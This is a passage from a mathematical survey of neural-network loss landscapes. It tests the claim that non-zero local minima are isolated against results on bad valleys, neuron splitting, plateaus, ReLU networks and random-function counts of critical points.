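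This is relevant to the other half of Proposition 1. Liao and Poggio pictured an enormous number of separate zero-error regions, whereas under Nguyen's conditions all the zero-error minima form a single region. The two-weight network shows this change on a small scale. With one example and one hidden unit, the solutions of ab = 1 form two separate branches, but adding a second hidden unit changes the equation to ab + cd = 1, whose solutions are all connected.

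These widths are large, but perhaps closer to practice than they sound. Li and colleagues note that the ImageNet dataset has about 1.2 million training images, while the widest layers of VGG and Inception, two well-known networks trained on it, have 3 million and 1.3 million units. But those layers are not the last hidden ones, and the theorems that allow a wide layer earlier in the network add conditions on the layers after it.

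### From a path to a zero eigenvalue

If there are no bad valleys, any remaining local minimum above the lowest attainable loss cannot be strict. Suppose one were strict. Then every other point in some small ball around it would have a higher loss. Because there are no bad valleys, a path along which the loss never rises leads from this minimum to a global minimum. Just after leaving the starting point, the path must pass through other points in the ball, where the loss is higher, which is a contradiction. Venturi and colleagues credit this observation to Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna.

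A local minimum whose Hessian eigenvalues are all positive is strict. Every non-zero local minimum in these networks therefore has at least one zero eigenvalue, provided the loss has second derivatives there.

The argument also works where counting last-layer weights does not. For example, the network with loss (vw² − 1)² has one output weight, no output bias and one example to fit, so the count doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. But the Hessian does have a zero eigenvalue at each non-zero local minimum. The argument also covers Nguyen's networks, where the wide layer may be far below the output.

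In this regime, the second half of Proposition 1 does not hold for any non-zero minimum. It is therefore false whenever such minima exist, even with the "usually" that Poggio and Liao added in 2018.

The answer can change with one fewer hidden unit. For any N distinct one-dimensional inputs, Li and colleagues construct an activation, targets and a network with N − 1 hidden units whose loss has a strict non-zero local minimum. The network has 2N − 2 weights, so it is overparameterised when N ≥ 3. Differentiating the loss twice shows that the minimum is also non-degenerate. The sum of gradient products gives positive curvature in the output-weight directions, and the term containing the errors does the same in every hidden-weight direction. All 2N − 2 eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, as Liao and Poggio expected.

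Because the minimum is non-degenerate, it persists under small changes to the data, though the activation and the targets were constructed to produce it. Li and colleagues also apply the method to Swish, a smooth activation used in practice, with one unit and three examples. The minimum they find has a loss of about 10,022 and, by direct calculation, Hessian eigenvalues of about 56 and 1.7. That network has only two weights, so Proposition 1 does not apply to it.

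### Non-zero minima at every width

None of this shows whether wide networks have non-zero local minima. Ding and colleagues found a counterexample to a theorem that had stood for decades. According to the theorem, every local minimum is global if the network has sigmoid units (a smooth S-shaped activation) and one hidden layer of at least N units, and the inputs differ in one coordinate. Ding and colleagues report that they first tried to prove a version of this for other activations. Their proof worked with one example and with two but failed with three, and the failure led them to counterexamples, including the one to the old theorem.

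Their results depend on the activation, the data and the width as follows, where p is the number of inputs and "generic" means all but a set of zero volume.

| Activation | Inputs and examples | Targets | Hidden layers | Non-zero local minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value, slope and curvature at some point | Generic inputs, N ≥ 3, N > (p² + 3p)/2 | Chosen to suit the inputs | Any number and width, with at least 2 units in the last | Exist |
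| Linear on some interval | Generic inputs, N > p + 1 | Generic | Each wider than the input, and the network able to fit the data | Exist |
| Sigmoid | One generic input, N > 5 | A set of positive volume | One, with at least N units | Exist |
| Continuous, with no peak or trough at height zero | One input, N = 1 | Any non-zero value | One, of any width | None |
| Analytic, with non-zero slope everywhere and non-zero value at 0 | One input, N = 2 | Any | One, with at least 2 units | None |

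The squaring activation has a local minimum with value zero, so it violates the condition for one training example. Adding 0.01 to its output removes both the violation and the loss's non-zero local minima. With three or more examples, no such fix works for smooth activations in general.

At the constructed minima, all the first layer's weights are zero and the biases give every hidden unit the same input for every example, so the network's output is constant. Ding and colleagues choose the targets so that the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs and with products of different inputs, but correlated with the squared inputs. To second order, a small change to the weights can then bend the output only in the direction that increases the error.

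An example with exponential units shows the mechanism exactly. Let the network compute the sum of v_j exp(w_j x) over m hidden units, and give it the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 0, 3 and 0. Set every w_j to zero and let the v_j be positive with sum 1. The output is then 1 everywhere, and the squared errors add up to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. If the outputs change by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, the loss becomes

6 + (δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²) + 2 Σ v_j (exp(−w_j) − 2 + exp(w_j)).

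Each bracket in the sum is at least zero, and is zero only when w_j = 0. The loss is therefore at least 6 whenever no v_j is negative. The targets peak in the middle, while every exponential with a positive weight is convex, so a flat line is the best available fit.

Three units can nevertheless fit the data, with hidden weights 0, 1 and −1 and output weights of about 8.52, −2.76 and −2.76. The three-stage path from the minimum to this solution transfers all the output weight to one unit, moves the other two units' hidden weights to 1 and −1, and then moves the output weights in a straight line to their final values. The loss stays at 6 during the first two stages and then falls to zero.

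The network has 2m weights. Its non-zero minima form a plateau of dimension m − 1, because the positive output weights can change relative to one another without changing the loss. The numbers of zero eigenvalues are easy to calculate.

| Hidden units | Weights | Zero eigenvalues at the non-zero minima | Zero eigenvalues at the exact fit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 17 |
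| 100 | 200 | 99 | 197 |

In this network, the zero-error minima have more flat directions than the non-zero minima, which supports Liao and Poggio. But the non-zero minima also gain a flat direction with every unit added, and they are not isolated points at any width.

The result in the first row of Ding and colleagues' table is limited because it holds only for chosen targets. They remove this restriction for sigmoid networks with one input. To do this, they find a strict minimum of a one-unit network, which survives small changes to the targets, and then split that unit into many copies. They call the condition on the number of examples mild because datasets can have more examples than the square of the number of inputs. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the condition would require more than 4.7 million images, and the training set has 50,000.

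### Activations with a straight segment

The counterexamples are far more general for ReLUs and other activations that are linear over some interval. In *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, Christof and Kowalczyk (2022) prove that the training problem has a continuum of non-zero local minima for every target function that is not affine (linear plus a constant). Their result covers fully connected networks of any depth with one output and at least two units in every hidden layer, provided the activations are continuous, non-polynomial and linear with non-zero slope over some interval. It holds for finite datasets and for targets specified over a whole region, and for most reasonable losses.

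At these minima every unit operates on the straight segment of its activation function, so the network behaves locally like a linear one. Its loss equals that of the best affine fit, and small changes to the weights cannot reduce it because they keep every unit on its segment. The hard part of such proofs had been showing that weights with lower loss exist elsewhere. Christof and Kowalczyk prove this using the universal approximation theorem, which says that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function.

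They also prove that the set has dimension at least K − p − 1 for a network with K weights and p inputs. If some layer has an activation with a constant segment, such as the ReLU, a similar set of dimension at least K − 1 exists at the loss of the best constant output. Zero-error minima for N examples ordinarily have dimension K − N, which is smaller than K − p − 1 when N exceeds p + 1.

For a fully connected ReLU network with one output and, like Liao and Poggio's, 188,810 weights, 3,072 inputs and 50,000 examples, any zero-error minima would ordinarily have dimension 138,810. Its non-zero minima at the best affine fit have dimension at least 185,737, and those at the best constant output have dimension at least 188,809. For these activations, the comparison is therefore the opposite of the one in Proposition 1. It also goes against the later conjecture in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*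 that the other critical points lie on sets of much lower dimension than the zero-error minima.

Christof and Kowalczyk's theorems are compatible with the absence of bad valleys, because in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of at least N units, a path of constant loss leads from each of these non-zero local minima to a point where the loss can decrease. But the gradient is zero in the interior of such a plateau, so gradient descent stops if it gets there. How often training starts near a plateau depends on the random initial weights.

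### Population loss and skip connections

The width condition depends on the number of training examples, so it gives no guarantee about the population loss. Venturi and colleagues show that for networks of any width with at least two inputs and ReLU, sigmoid or another non-negative, non-polynomial activation, some data distribution gives the population loss arbitrarily bad valleys. They warn that proofs about the empirical loss at width N do not address the geometry that matters for the population loss.

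Their distributions are worst cases. For activations like the ReLU, they also prove that, with high probability, a path along which the loss never increases leads from a random starting point to within λ of the lowest possible loss, provided the width is at least roughly 1/λ, up to a logarithmic factor. Wide networks may still have valleys, but a path from a random start is likely to get stuck in one only at low loss.

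Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, give an explicit example of a non-zero local minimum in the teacher-student setting, where "overparameterised" means the student is wider than the teacher. The teacher has two inputs and three ReLUs, with incoming weights of length 1 at angles of 0°, 150° and 240° and output weights of 1. Inputs follow a standard normal distribution. At every student width of three or more, the population loss has a non-zero local minimum at which all the student's output weights are positive. The minimum is strict at width three and flat at all greater widths.

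Here, "strict" means strict in coordinates that give each unit one direction and one overall strength. In the ordinary weights, even the minimum at width three is degenerate, because multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

Adding a linear skip connection, a set of trainable weights that run directly from input to output, removes these minima for some teachers. If the teacher has positive output weights and its units' directions all lie in one plane, then for any student at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative output weights has zero loss.

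A ReLU's output is half the absolute value of its input plus half the input itself. Without the skip, the student's units must match both the absolute-value part and the linear part of the teacher, and the loss contains a separate penalty for a mismatch in the linear part. With the skip, the direct connection can fit the linear part by itself, so the penalty disappears. The proof then shows that the absolute-value part has no non-zero minimum of the required kind.

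The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and applies to the population loss. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary. For finite data that resemble the normal distribution closely enough, they rule out only non-zero minima that are the lowest points within a ball of fixed radius, so narrower ones may exist.

*On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) uses a different kind of skip connection and proves a result for finite data. If at least N hidden units, in any layers, connect directly to the output, the loss has no bad valleys. A network with a narrow last layer can meet this condition by connecting units in lower layers to the output. The result does not rule out flat non-zero minima.

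### Landscapes without bad valleys that are hard to train on

Training is not guaranteed to succeed even when the loss has no bad valleys. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks by joining maps with several inputs into a tree. Each map is linear in each of its inputs separately, so a network of them can multiply signals and carry out logical operations. They prove that, for every target the network can represent, the population loss has no bad valleys and any local minimum of smallest norm is global. Unlike the theorems for ordinary non-linear networks, this result needs no extra width.

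The same networks can represent parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among a chosen subset of the inputs is odd or even. An earlier theorem by Michael Kearns implies that gradient descent cannot learn an unknown parity in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs. Bad local minima cannot explain this failure in tree tensor networks.

Furman and colleagues trace the difficulty to degenerate saddles instead. Every critical point that is not a global minimum lies where the network's maps have lost rank. For parity of n inputs, they find a saddle at a half-learned solution. A small step away from it reduces the loss by at most a constant times the step length to the power n/2. With 40 inputs, a step of length 0.1 can therefore reduce the loss by only about 10⁻²⁰, up to that constant. Here the highly degenerate points have non-zero loss, and their flatness hinders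 training.

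## Duplicated neurons and flat sets of non-zero critical points

Duplicating a hidden unit produces flat sets of critical points for any training data and at any width. The construction starts from a critical point of a narrow network, copies one hidden unit together with its incoming weights, and splits the unit's output weight between the original and the copy. The wider network computes the same function however the weight is split. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that every such split gives a critical point of the wider network's loss. These points form a straight line, so none of them is isolated. If the narrow network's loss is above zero, the line matters for Proposition 1 when it contains local minima and not only saddles.

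### Splitting a unit

Suppose a hidden unit contributes vσ(w·x) to the output, where w is its list of incoming weights, v its output weight and σ the activation. Replace it with two units that both have incoming weights w, and give them output weights λv and (1 − λ)v. Their contributions add up to vσ(w·x) for every λ, including negative values and values above 1. The gradient stays zero for two reasons:

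1. Each copy has the same activity as the original unit on every example, and the errors have not changed. The slope of the loss with respect to each copy's output weight therefore equals the original slope, which was zero.
2. The slope with respect to a copy's incoming weights is the original slope multiplied by that copy's share, λ or 1 − λ. This is also zero.

With n copies, the shares can be any n numbers that add up to 1, so the critical points form a flat set of dimension n − 1. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call this set a stationary plateau and the operation neuron splitting. They also prove that a point made by splitting is critical only if the narrow network was at a critical point.

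Every critical point of a narrow network therefore reappears in all wider ones at the same loss. The loss is constant along the plateau, so the Hessian there has at least one zero eigenvalue for each added unit. For example, the non-zero minima of the network of exponential units in the previous section come from splitting a single unit with w = 0 and v = 1.

### Which points on the plateau are minima

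Suppose the narrow network is at a local minimum with non-zero loss. In the wider network, the two copies can do something the original unit could not, which is to move apart. Let d be the difference between their incoming weights after a small move. To second order, the squared loss then changes by the sum of two parts. One is the change the narrow network would see if its single unit took the average of the copies' incoming weights, weighted by their shares. The other is

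λ(1 − λ) dᵀBd, where B = v Σ e_i σ''(w·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

Here e_i is the error on example i and σ'' is the second derivative of the activation. The narrow network's part cannot be negative, because that network is at a minimum. The sign of the other part depends on λ and the eigenvalues of B. Ding and colleagues call B the inner Hessian. Up to a factor of 2, it is the error-weighted part of the Hessian formula, restricted to one unit's incoming weights.

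The cases are easy to compute for a single exponential unit with w = 0 and v = 1, which outputs 1 for every input. In each row of the table, these parameters are a non-degenerate local minimum of the one-unit network's loss.

| Inputs | Targets | Loss | Eigenvalues of B | Local minima after splitting in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 < λ < 1 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | λ < 0 and λ > 1 |
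| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1 | 1 and −1 | None |

When both shares are positive, moving the copies apart raises the outputs at the ends relative to the middle, because an average of exponentials curves upward. This lowers the loss when the targets dip in the middle and raises it when they peak there. With targets 1.5, 0, 1.5 and equal shares, incoming weights of 0.5 and −0.5 lower the loss from 1.5 to about 1.28. With targets 0, 3, 0, the loss can fall only if one share is zero or negative. For example, shares of 1.5 and −0.5 with incoming weights of 0.1 and 0.3 lower it from 6 to about 5.94. For the data set with two-dimensional inputs, separating the copies along one of the two axes can always lower the loss.

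All three two-unit networks have more weights than examples, so a surplus of weights does not prevent lines of non-zero local minima. In networks wide enough to rule out strict non-zero minima, any non-zero minima must be flat, as these are.

Fukumizu and Amari proved this result for two copies and one output, assuming a non-degenerate minimum in the narrow network. Ding and colleagues drop that assumption and allow any number of copies. Their classification covers networks with one hidden layer, one output, the squared loss and a twice-differentiable activation.

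| The split unit, at a local minimum with non-zero loss | Shares that give local minima | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues of B positive | All shares positive | Mixed |
| All eigenvalues of B negative | One share positive, all others negative | Mixed |
| B has eigenvalues of both signs | None | All saddles |
| B is not zero, but has some zero eigenvalues and the rest of one sign | Only the two patterns above are possible | Contains saddles |
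| B is zero, but tiny changes to the incoming weights can make the unit's activity correlate with the errors | Not determined | Contains saddles |
| Small changes to the incoming weights leave the unit's activity the same on every example | All | All minima |

A plateau made up only of minima is rare for smooth activations. It needs something like an activation with a constant segment, which a sigmoid lacks, and a unit whose inputs all fall inside that segment. The table omits a minor case, units whose activity changes but never correlates with the errors.

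Duplicating neurons at a saddle of the narrow network produces only saddles. Some small change to the narrow network's weights lowers its loss, and the wide network's weights can be changed to match. Each copy's incoming weights change as the original unit's would, and the copies divide the change in output weight according to their shares. The two networks still compute the same function, so the loss falls by the same amount. Ding and colleagues also prove that the loss has no local maxima except where it is locally constant, so every point on a plateau is either a minimum or a saddle.

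The loss is constant along a mixed plateau, but it can fall once the shares leave the region of minima. Fukumizu and Amari used this to explain why training curves often stay level for a long time and then drop suddenly. Such a pause is easy to mistake for a true local minimum. When a network learns from one example at a time, noise moves the weights randomly along the segment of minima until they reach the saddles. Gradient descent without noise stays at the minimum it reaches.

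### How flat these minima are

The inner Hessian B also shows how zero-error and non-zero minima differ in flatness. Suppose that the narrow network's minimum is non-degenerate and all the eigenvalues of B have the sign that makes the split point a minimum. Each added unit then contributes exactly one zero eigenvalue, because the output weight can be redistributed among the copies without changing the loss, whereas moving the unit's incoming weights away from the other copies raises the loss. At a zero-error minimum, B is zero because all the errors are zero, so every weight of the added unit contributes a zero eigenvalue. Splitting a unit with 100 incoming weights therefore adds one zero eigenvalue at the non-zero minimum and 101 at the zero-error minimum.

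For smooth activations, then, the difference Liao and Poggio had in mind is real, but it concerns the number of flat directions and does not make the non-zero minima isolated or non-degenerate.

Networks with several outputs have fewer plateaus that contain minima. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, showed that splitting a unit at a minimum of such a network usually gives only saddles. With one output, the zero gradient means that the errors are uncorrelated with every change that the incoming weights can make to the unit's activity. With ten outputs, the zero gradient constrains only one combination of the ten errors, weighted by the unit's ten output weights. After splitting, the copies can have output weights in different proportions. If the errors of any one output correlate with changes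 in the unit's activity, some small move of the copies lowers the loss. All ten sets of correlations would vanish only by coincidence or if the error were zero.

### ReLU networks

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and dividing its output weights by the same positive number moves the weights along a curve of constant loss. If one point on the curve is critical, so are all the others. The Hessian at these points therefore has a zero eigenvalue in the curve's direction, provided that no training example gives a ReLU an input of exactly zero.

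Every critical point of a ReLU network with at least one active unit is therefore degenerate, whatever its loss. This contradicts the claim about non-zero minima as literally worded in both 2017 and 2018. But rescaling gives only one flat direction per hidden unit. A unit with 3,072 inputs, a bias and one output weight has 3,074 parameters, so the symmetry explains only about one zero eigenvalue per 3,074 parameters. Fixing the length of each unit's incoming weights also removes the symmetry without restricting the functions the network can compute.

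The piecewise linear shape of the ReLU has a larger effect. Fukumizu and colleagues take any local minimum of a narrow ReLU network and add units that are inactive on every training example. These units contribute nothing to the training loss and stay inactive when their weights change slightly. The loss near the new point therefore depends only on the original weights, so the point is still a local minimum. This works for any number of outputs. With 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, each inactive unit adds 3,083 flat directions, one for each of its parameters.

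If a network has one output and no training example sits at an active unit's corner, copying that unit at a local minimum gives another local minimum, however the output weight is divided between the copies. On the examples where the unit is active, two copies with input weights w₁ and w₂ and output weights v₁ and v₂ contribute (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)·x, which a single unit could also contribute. Any small change to the copies therefore has the same effect on the training outputs as some small change to the original unit. Each new weight adds a flat direction. With several outputs, copying an active unit usually gives saddles, as in smooth networks.

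This removes the advantage that zero-error minima have in smooth networks. Suppose a narrow ReLU network with K₀ weights has a non-zero local minimum, and we add inactive units until the network has K weights. The widened minimum has at least K − K₀ zero eigenvalues, while zero-error minima ordinarily have K − bN. If the narrow network had fewer weights than conditions (K₀ < bN), the non-zero minimum is more degenerate. The large plateaus that Christof and Kowalczyk found at the best affine fit follow the same pattern.

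Fukumizu and colleagues also compared tanh and ReLU networks at zero error. They generated ten noisy training examples from a network with one hidden unit and fitted them exactly with five hidden units. They then added idle units and disturbed all the weights with random noise, over 1,000 trials. As they added units, the error on new data grew in the tanh networks but not in the ReLU networks. An idle tanh unit can have zero incoming weights and a non-zero output weight, so a small change to its incoming weights alters the output, whereas an inactive ReLU unit stays inactive. Even among zero-error minima, the number of flat directions depends on the activation as well as on K and N.

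### Counting the flat pieces

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compare the number of critical sets made by copying neurons with the number of zero-error sets. They consider networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and write r* for the smallest width that can reach zero error. They assume that the zero-error solution at that width is unique apart from reordering the neurons, and they call a network overparameterised if its width m exceeds r*.

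Take a critical point of a network with r units, where r is less than r*, so its loss is above zero. To place it in a network with m units, give each of the m units one of the r lists of incoming weights, using each list at least once. Each assignment gives one flat piece of dimension m − r. The number of assignments is

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m, summed over i from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. For example, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to give four units one of two lists, and two of them use only one list, so G(2, 4) = 14. There is only one way to give four units the same list, so G(1, 4) = 1.

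Zero-error solutions allow a further possibility. Some units can be idle, either because their output weights are zero or because units with the same incoming weights have output weights that cancel. At zero error, an idle unit can have any incoming weights. At a non-zero critical point it generally cannot, because its activity would correlate with the errors and the loss would then have a slope in its output weight. The number of zero-error pieces is therefore

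T(r*, m) = G(r*, m) + Σ C(m, u) G(r*, m − u) g(u), summed over u from 1 to m − r*,

where u is the number of idle units and g(u) is the number of ways to sort them into groups. For r* = 3 and m = 4, there are G(3, 4) = 81 − 48 + 3 = 36 pieces in which one unit is a copy of another. The idle unit can be any of the four, and the remaining three can take the three lists in six orders, which gives 24 more. The total is T(3, 4) = 60. For comparison, each critical point of a two-unit network gives 14 pieces at this width, and each critical point of a one-unit network gives one.

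The 60 zero-error pieces form a single connected set. At width 3, the minimum, there are six separate zero-error points, one for each order of the units. Adding a fourth, idle unit is enough to connect them in one flat region. The idle unit takes on another unit's incoming weights and then its output weight, which leaves the other unit idle and free to move. Repeating this puts the units in any order without changing the loss.

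With h = m − r* extra units, for large r* and fixed h, each critical point at width r* − 1 gives about r*/(2(h + 1)) times as many pieces as there are zero-error pieces. For r* = 30, this approximation gives a ratio of 7.5 when h = 1 and 5 when h = 2, while the exact ratios are 6.65 and 4.05. In a network with several hidden layers, the ratios for the layers multiply, so three layers with a ratio of 6.65 each give a total ratio of nearly 300.

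In very wide networks the comparison reverses, and the zero-error flat sets outnumber the non-zero ones. This happens because G(r, m) grows like r^m for fixed r, and zero-error solutions have more distinct lists to distribute. Idle units widen the gap. The reversal occurs at a smaller width when r* is small. The table gives exact counts for r* = 4, assuming that each narrower width has only one critical point apart from reorderings.

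| Width m | Zero-error pieces | Non-zero critical pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 360 | 181 |
| 10 | 20,479,560 | 57,003 |

Şimşek and colleagues ran experiments with a teacher of four sigmoid units and 1,681 inputs on a two-dimensional grid. Students with five units reached zero error from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 units reached it from all of them. They saw the same contrast with three hidden layers. Another experiment used an activation that added a softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) to a sigmoid, and all 50 students with ten units reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. All 500 hidden units in those students were either copies of teacher units or idle, as the theory predicts.

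The runs fit the general trend, but the counts can't explain them. At width 5 the table has twice as many zero-error pieces as non-zero ones, yet many runs failed. A student with five units, two inputs and no biases has 15 weights, while the pieces have between one and four dimensions, so they all have zero volume in weight space. The chance of reaching a piece depends on its basin of attraction. Pieces that contain only strict saddles attract almost no starting points, however many there are, while a single piece with a segment of minima can attract a sizeable share. The counts treat both kinds equally. They also count the zero-error pieces separately, although these are all connected, and leave out any critical point that does not come from copying neurons.

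Saddles can slow training even when it doesn't end at one. When Şimşek and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the gradient in narrow networks shrank and then grew again, as it would if training approached a saddle and escaped. These episodes were shorter in wider networks.

### How often training reaches plateaus

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often training ends on a plateau. They trained networks with one to five hidden units on a function of two inputs, from 100 random starts at the smallest width and 1,600 at the largest. They followed the path of gradient descent with very small steps by solving its differential equation numerically until training converged. In networks without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended at a plateau. In those runs, the final network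 had at least two units with identical incoming weights, and its loss exactly matched that of a narrower network.

The authors then checked that one of these plateaus behaved as the theory predicts. They split a unit at different values of λ and nudged the weights slightly in the direction of lowest curvature. Runs that started between λ = 0 and λ = 1 returned to the plateau, while those that started outside this segment moved to other minima.

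When they added biases, plateaus with minima almost disappeared. This is probably because a bias is one more incoming weight, so it adds a row and a column to the inner Hessian, and all the eigenvalues must still have the same sign for a plateau to contain minima. Fukumizu and Amari had noted that with one input and no bias, the inner Hessian is a single number, so unless it is zero, some segment of the line always consists of minima. Most practical networks have biases and several outputs, and both make plateaus of this kind less likely.

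### Channels to infinity

Networks with biases often ended in a different flat region. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels that run parallel to lines of saddles. Along a channel, two units' incoming weights become more and more alike, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

The pair of units approximates a derivative. Suppose two tanh units receive x + 0.01 and x − 0.01, and have output weights 50 and −50. Their combined output is 50[tanh(x + 0.01) − tanh(x − 0.01)], which is almost exactly the slope of tanh at x. Shrinking the gap tenfold and raising the output weights tenfold improves the approximation, but it becomes exact only in the limit of infinite weights. In general, the limit is an ordinary unit plus a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the inputs by the activation's slope,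 and no pair of ordinary units with finite weights computes that function exactly.

Martinelli and colleagues expanded the loss in ε, half the distance between the two lists of incoming weights. The output weights grow like 1/ε, and the remaining possible reduction in loss shrinks like ε². When the output weights become ten times larger, the remaining reduction falls by a factor of 100 and the slope along the channel by a factor of 1,000. A run in a channel therefore looks as if it has converged to a flat minimum with finite weights. Because the numerical runs never stopped at such a minimum, they conclude that the minima lie at infinity. To test this, they repeatedly halved ε and let the other weights readjust. The loss kept falling as predicted, but they have no general proof.

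To measure how common channels are, they trained 4,420 networks with biases, most with one hidden layer and some with two or three. The targets were a modified Rosenbrock function, which has a curved valley, and random functions of four degrees of roughness. They counted a run as ending in a channel if it met three criteria:

1. The norm of the weights exceeded 1,000.
2. The cosine distance between two units' incoming weights was below 0.001, which means an angle of less than about 2.6 degrees.
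3. More than 90% of the latest weight update lay in the directions that belong to the channel.

A substantial share of runs met these criteria on every type of target, and the share was larger for rougher functions. Channels also appeared in every layer of deeper networks, sometimes in several layers at once, and sometimes with three or more units in a group. The losses in channels were similar to those at minima with finite weights.

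These results weaken the idea that training avoids solutions with non-zero loss because they are sharp points. But neither set of experiments is overparameterised in the sense of Proposition 1. Martinelli and colleagues' largest single-layer network has fewer than 300 weights for 10,000 examples, and even Şimşek and colleagues' 45-unit students have fewer than 200 weights for 1,681 examples. The experiments show that gradient descent can often reach flat regions with non-zero loss, but not how often it does so when there are more weights than fitting conditions.

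Channels are also steep in other directions. Their largest Hessian eigenvalue grows like 1/ε², so it becomes 100 times larger when the output weights grow tenfold. An ordinary optimiser therefore stops partway along, where this eigenvalue reaches the limit set by the step size. This happened in an experiment on a network with two hidden units and four weights, where both SGD and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, reached the entrance to a channel and soon got stuck. The network has a plateau of minima, a channel with a high loss and a channel with a low loss. Its global minimum lies at the infinite end of the low-loss channel, so even a small penalty on large weights would prevent training from reaching it.

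## Average counts of stationary points in random models

The piece counts in the previous section leave out every critical point (or stationary point) that does not come from copying neurons. Physicists and statisticians have a method that includes them all when the data are random, which makes the loss a random function. The method gives the average number of critical points at each loss level and with each number of descending directions. This average counts only real critical points, whereas Bezout's number is an upper bound that includes complex solutions.

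### The Kac-Rice formula

Let L be a random loss with K weights and let H be its Hessian. The Kac-Rice formula for the expected number of critical points with some property A is

E[number] = ∫ ρ_w(0) · E[ |det H(w)| · 1_A(w) | ∇L(w) = 0 ] dw.

The integral runs over all weight settings w. The factor ρ_w(0) is the probability density of the gradient at w, evaluated at zero, so it is larger where the gradient is more likely to be near zero. The indicator 1_A(w) is 1 if w has the required property, such as a loss below 0.1 or at most three negative Hessian eigenvalues, and 0 otherwise. The vertical bar means that the average covers only loss functions whose gradient at w is zero.

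The determinant is needed because the gradient stays small over a larger region near a flat critical point than near a sharp one. The size of this region is proportional to 1/|det H|, so multiplying by |det H| makes every critical point count once.

A random function on a circle illustrates the formula. Let L(θ) = a cos θ + b sin θ + c cos 2θ + d sin 2θ, where the coefficients are independent standard normal variables. At every θ, the slope is normal with variance 1 + 4 = 5, and the second derivative is normal with variance 1 + 16 = 17 and independent of the slope. The density of the slope at zero is about 0.178, and the average absolute value of the second derivative is about 3.29. Multiplying these by the length of the circle, 2π, gives an average of 3.69 critical points. Such a function has either two or four critical points, so about 84% of draws have four, two of which are minima.

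The absolute value makes the formula hard to evaluate, but removing it changes what the formula counts. Without it, each minimum on the circle counts as +1 and each maximum as −1, so the total is zero for every draw. Kent-Dobias (2026) explains in *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking* that the signed count depends on the shape of the space and not on the function.

The average number of stationary points usually grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of weights K, roughly as e^(ΣK). The rate Σ is called the complexity. With 1,000 weights, a rate of 0.01 gives an average of roughly 22,000 stationary points, and a rate of −0.01 gives roughly 0.00005. A negative rate means that stationary points are very unlikely to exist when K is large, because the probability that at least one exists cannot exceed the average number. A positive rate is weaker evidence that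 they typically exist, because a few rare datasets can raise the average. If one dataset in a million produced a billion minima and the others none, the average would be 1,000.

### The spin-glass analogy

Physicists developed these counts for spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with random interactions. The standard toy model is a random polynomial of many variables on a sphere, and its value is called the energy. Stationary points above a threshold energy are typically saddles, with a number of descending directions proportional to the dimension, and those below it are typically minima. For cubic polynomials, the threshold is about −1.155 per dimension, according to a formula in Kent-Dobias (2024), *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*. The lowest energy is about −1.172 per dimension and a random point has energy near zero, so almost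 all the local minima lie in the lowest 1.5% of that range.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, argued that the loss of a ReLU network has the same form, with the polynomial's degree equal to the number of layers. They predicted that local minima of large networks have losses in a narrow band just above the lowest loss, and that poor minima become exponentially rare as the network grows. The saddle argument of Dauphin and colleagues draws on the same theory of random functions.

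The analogy needed strong assumptions. One was that each path from input to output switches on or off independently of the input, although in a ReLU network the input determines which paths are active. Another was that every path has its own independent, normally distributed input, although thousands of paths share each real input. The same year, Choromanska and two co-authors posed removing such assumptions as an open problem. In his 2016 paper on deep linear networks, Kawaguchi dropped the independence of the inputs and several other assumptions, but for non-linear networks he still needed a version of the assumption about path activation.

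Applying the spin-glass model to Proposition 1 raises a more basic difficulty. The model's energy is a Gaussian random function, meaning that its values at any finite set of points are jointly normal, and with probability one all its critical points on the sphere are non-degenerate. The model therefore has isolated global minima, whereas an overparameterised network that can fit its data has a continuous set of them. The model agrees with Liao and Poggio about non-zero minima only because all its minima are isolated. A squared loss also isn't Gaussian, since a normal variable with mean zero is negative half the time but a sum of squares is never negative.

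### Counts for models fitted to data

Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, proved a theorem for losses built from training examples with normally distributed inputs. It covers models that depend on each input only through a fixed number m of weighted sums, while the input dimension p and the number of examples N grow in proportion. These include networks with one hidden layer of m smooth units and fixed output weights, which have K = mp trainable weights.

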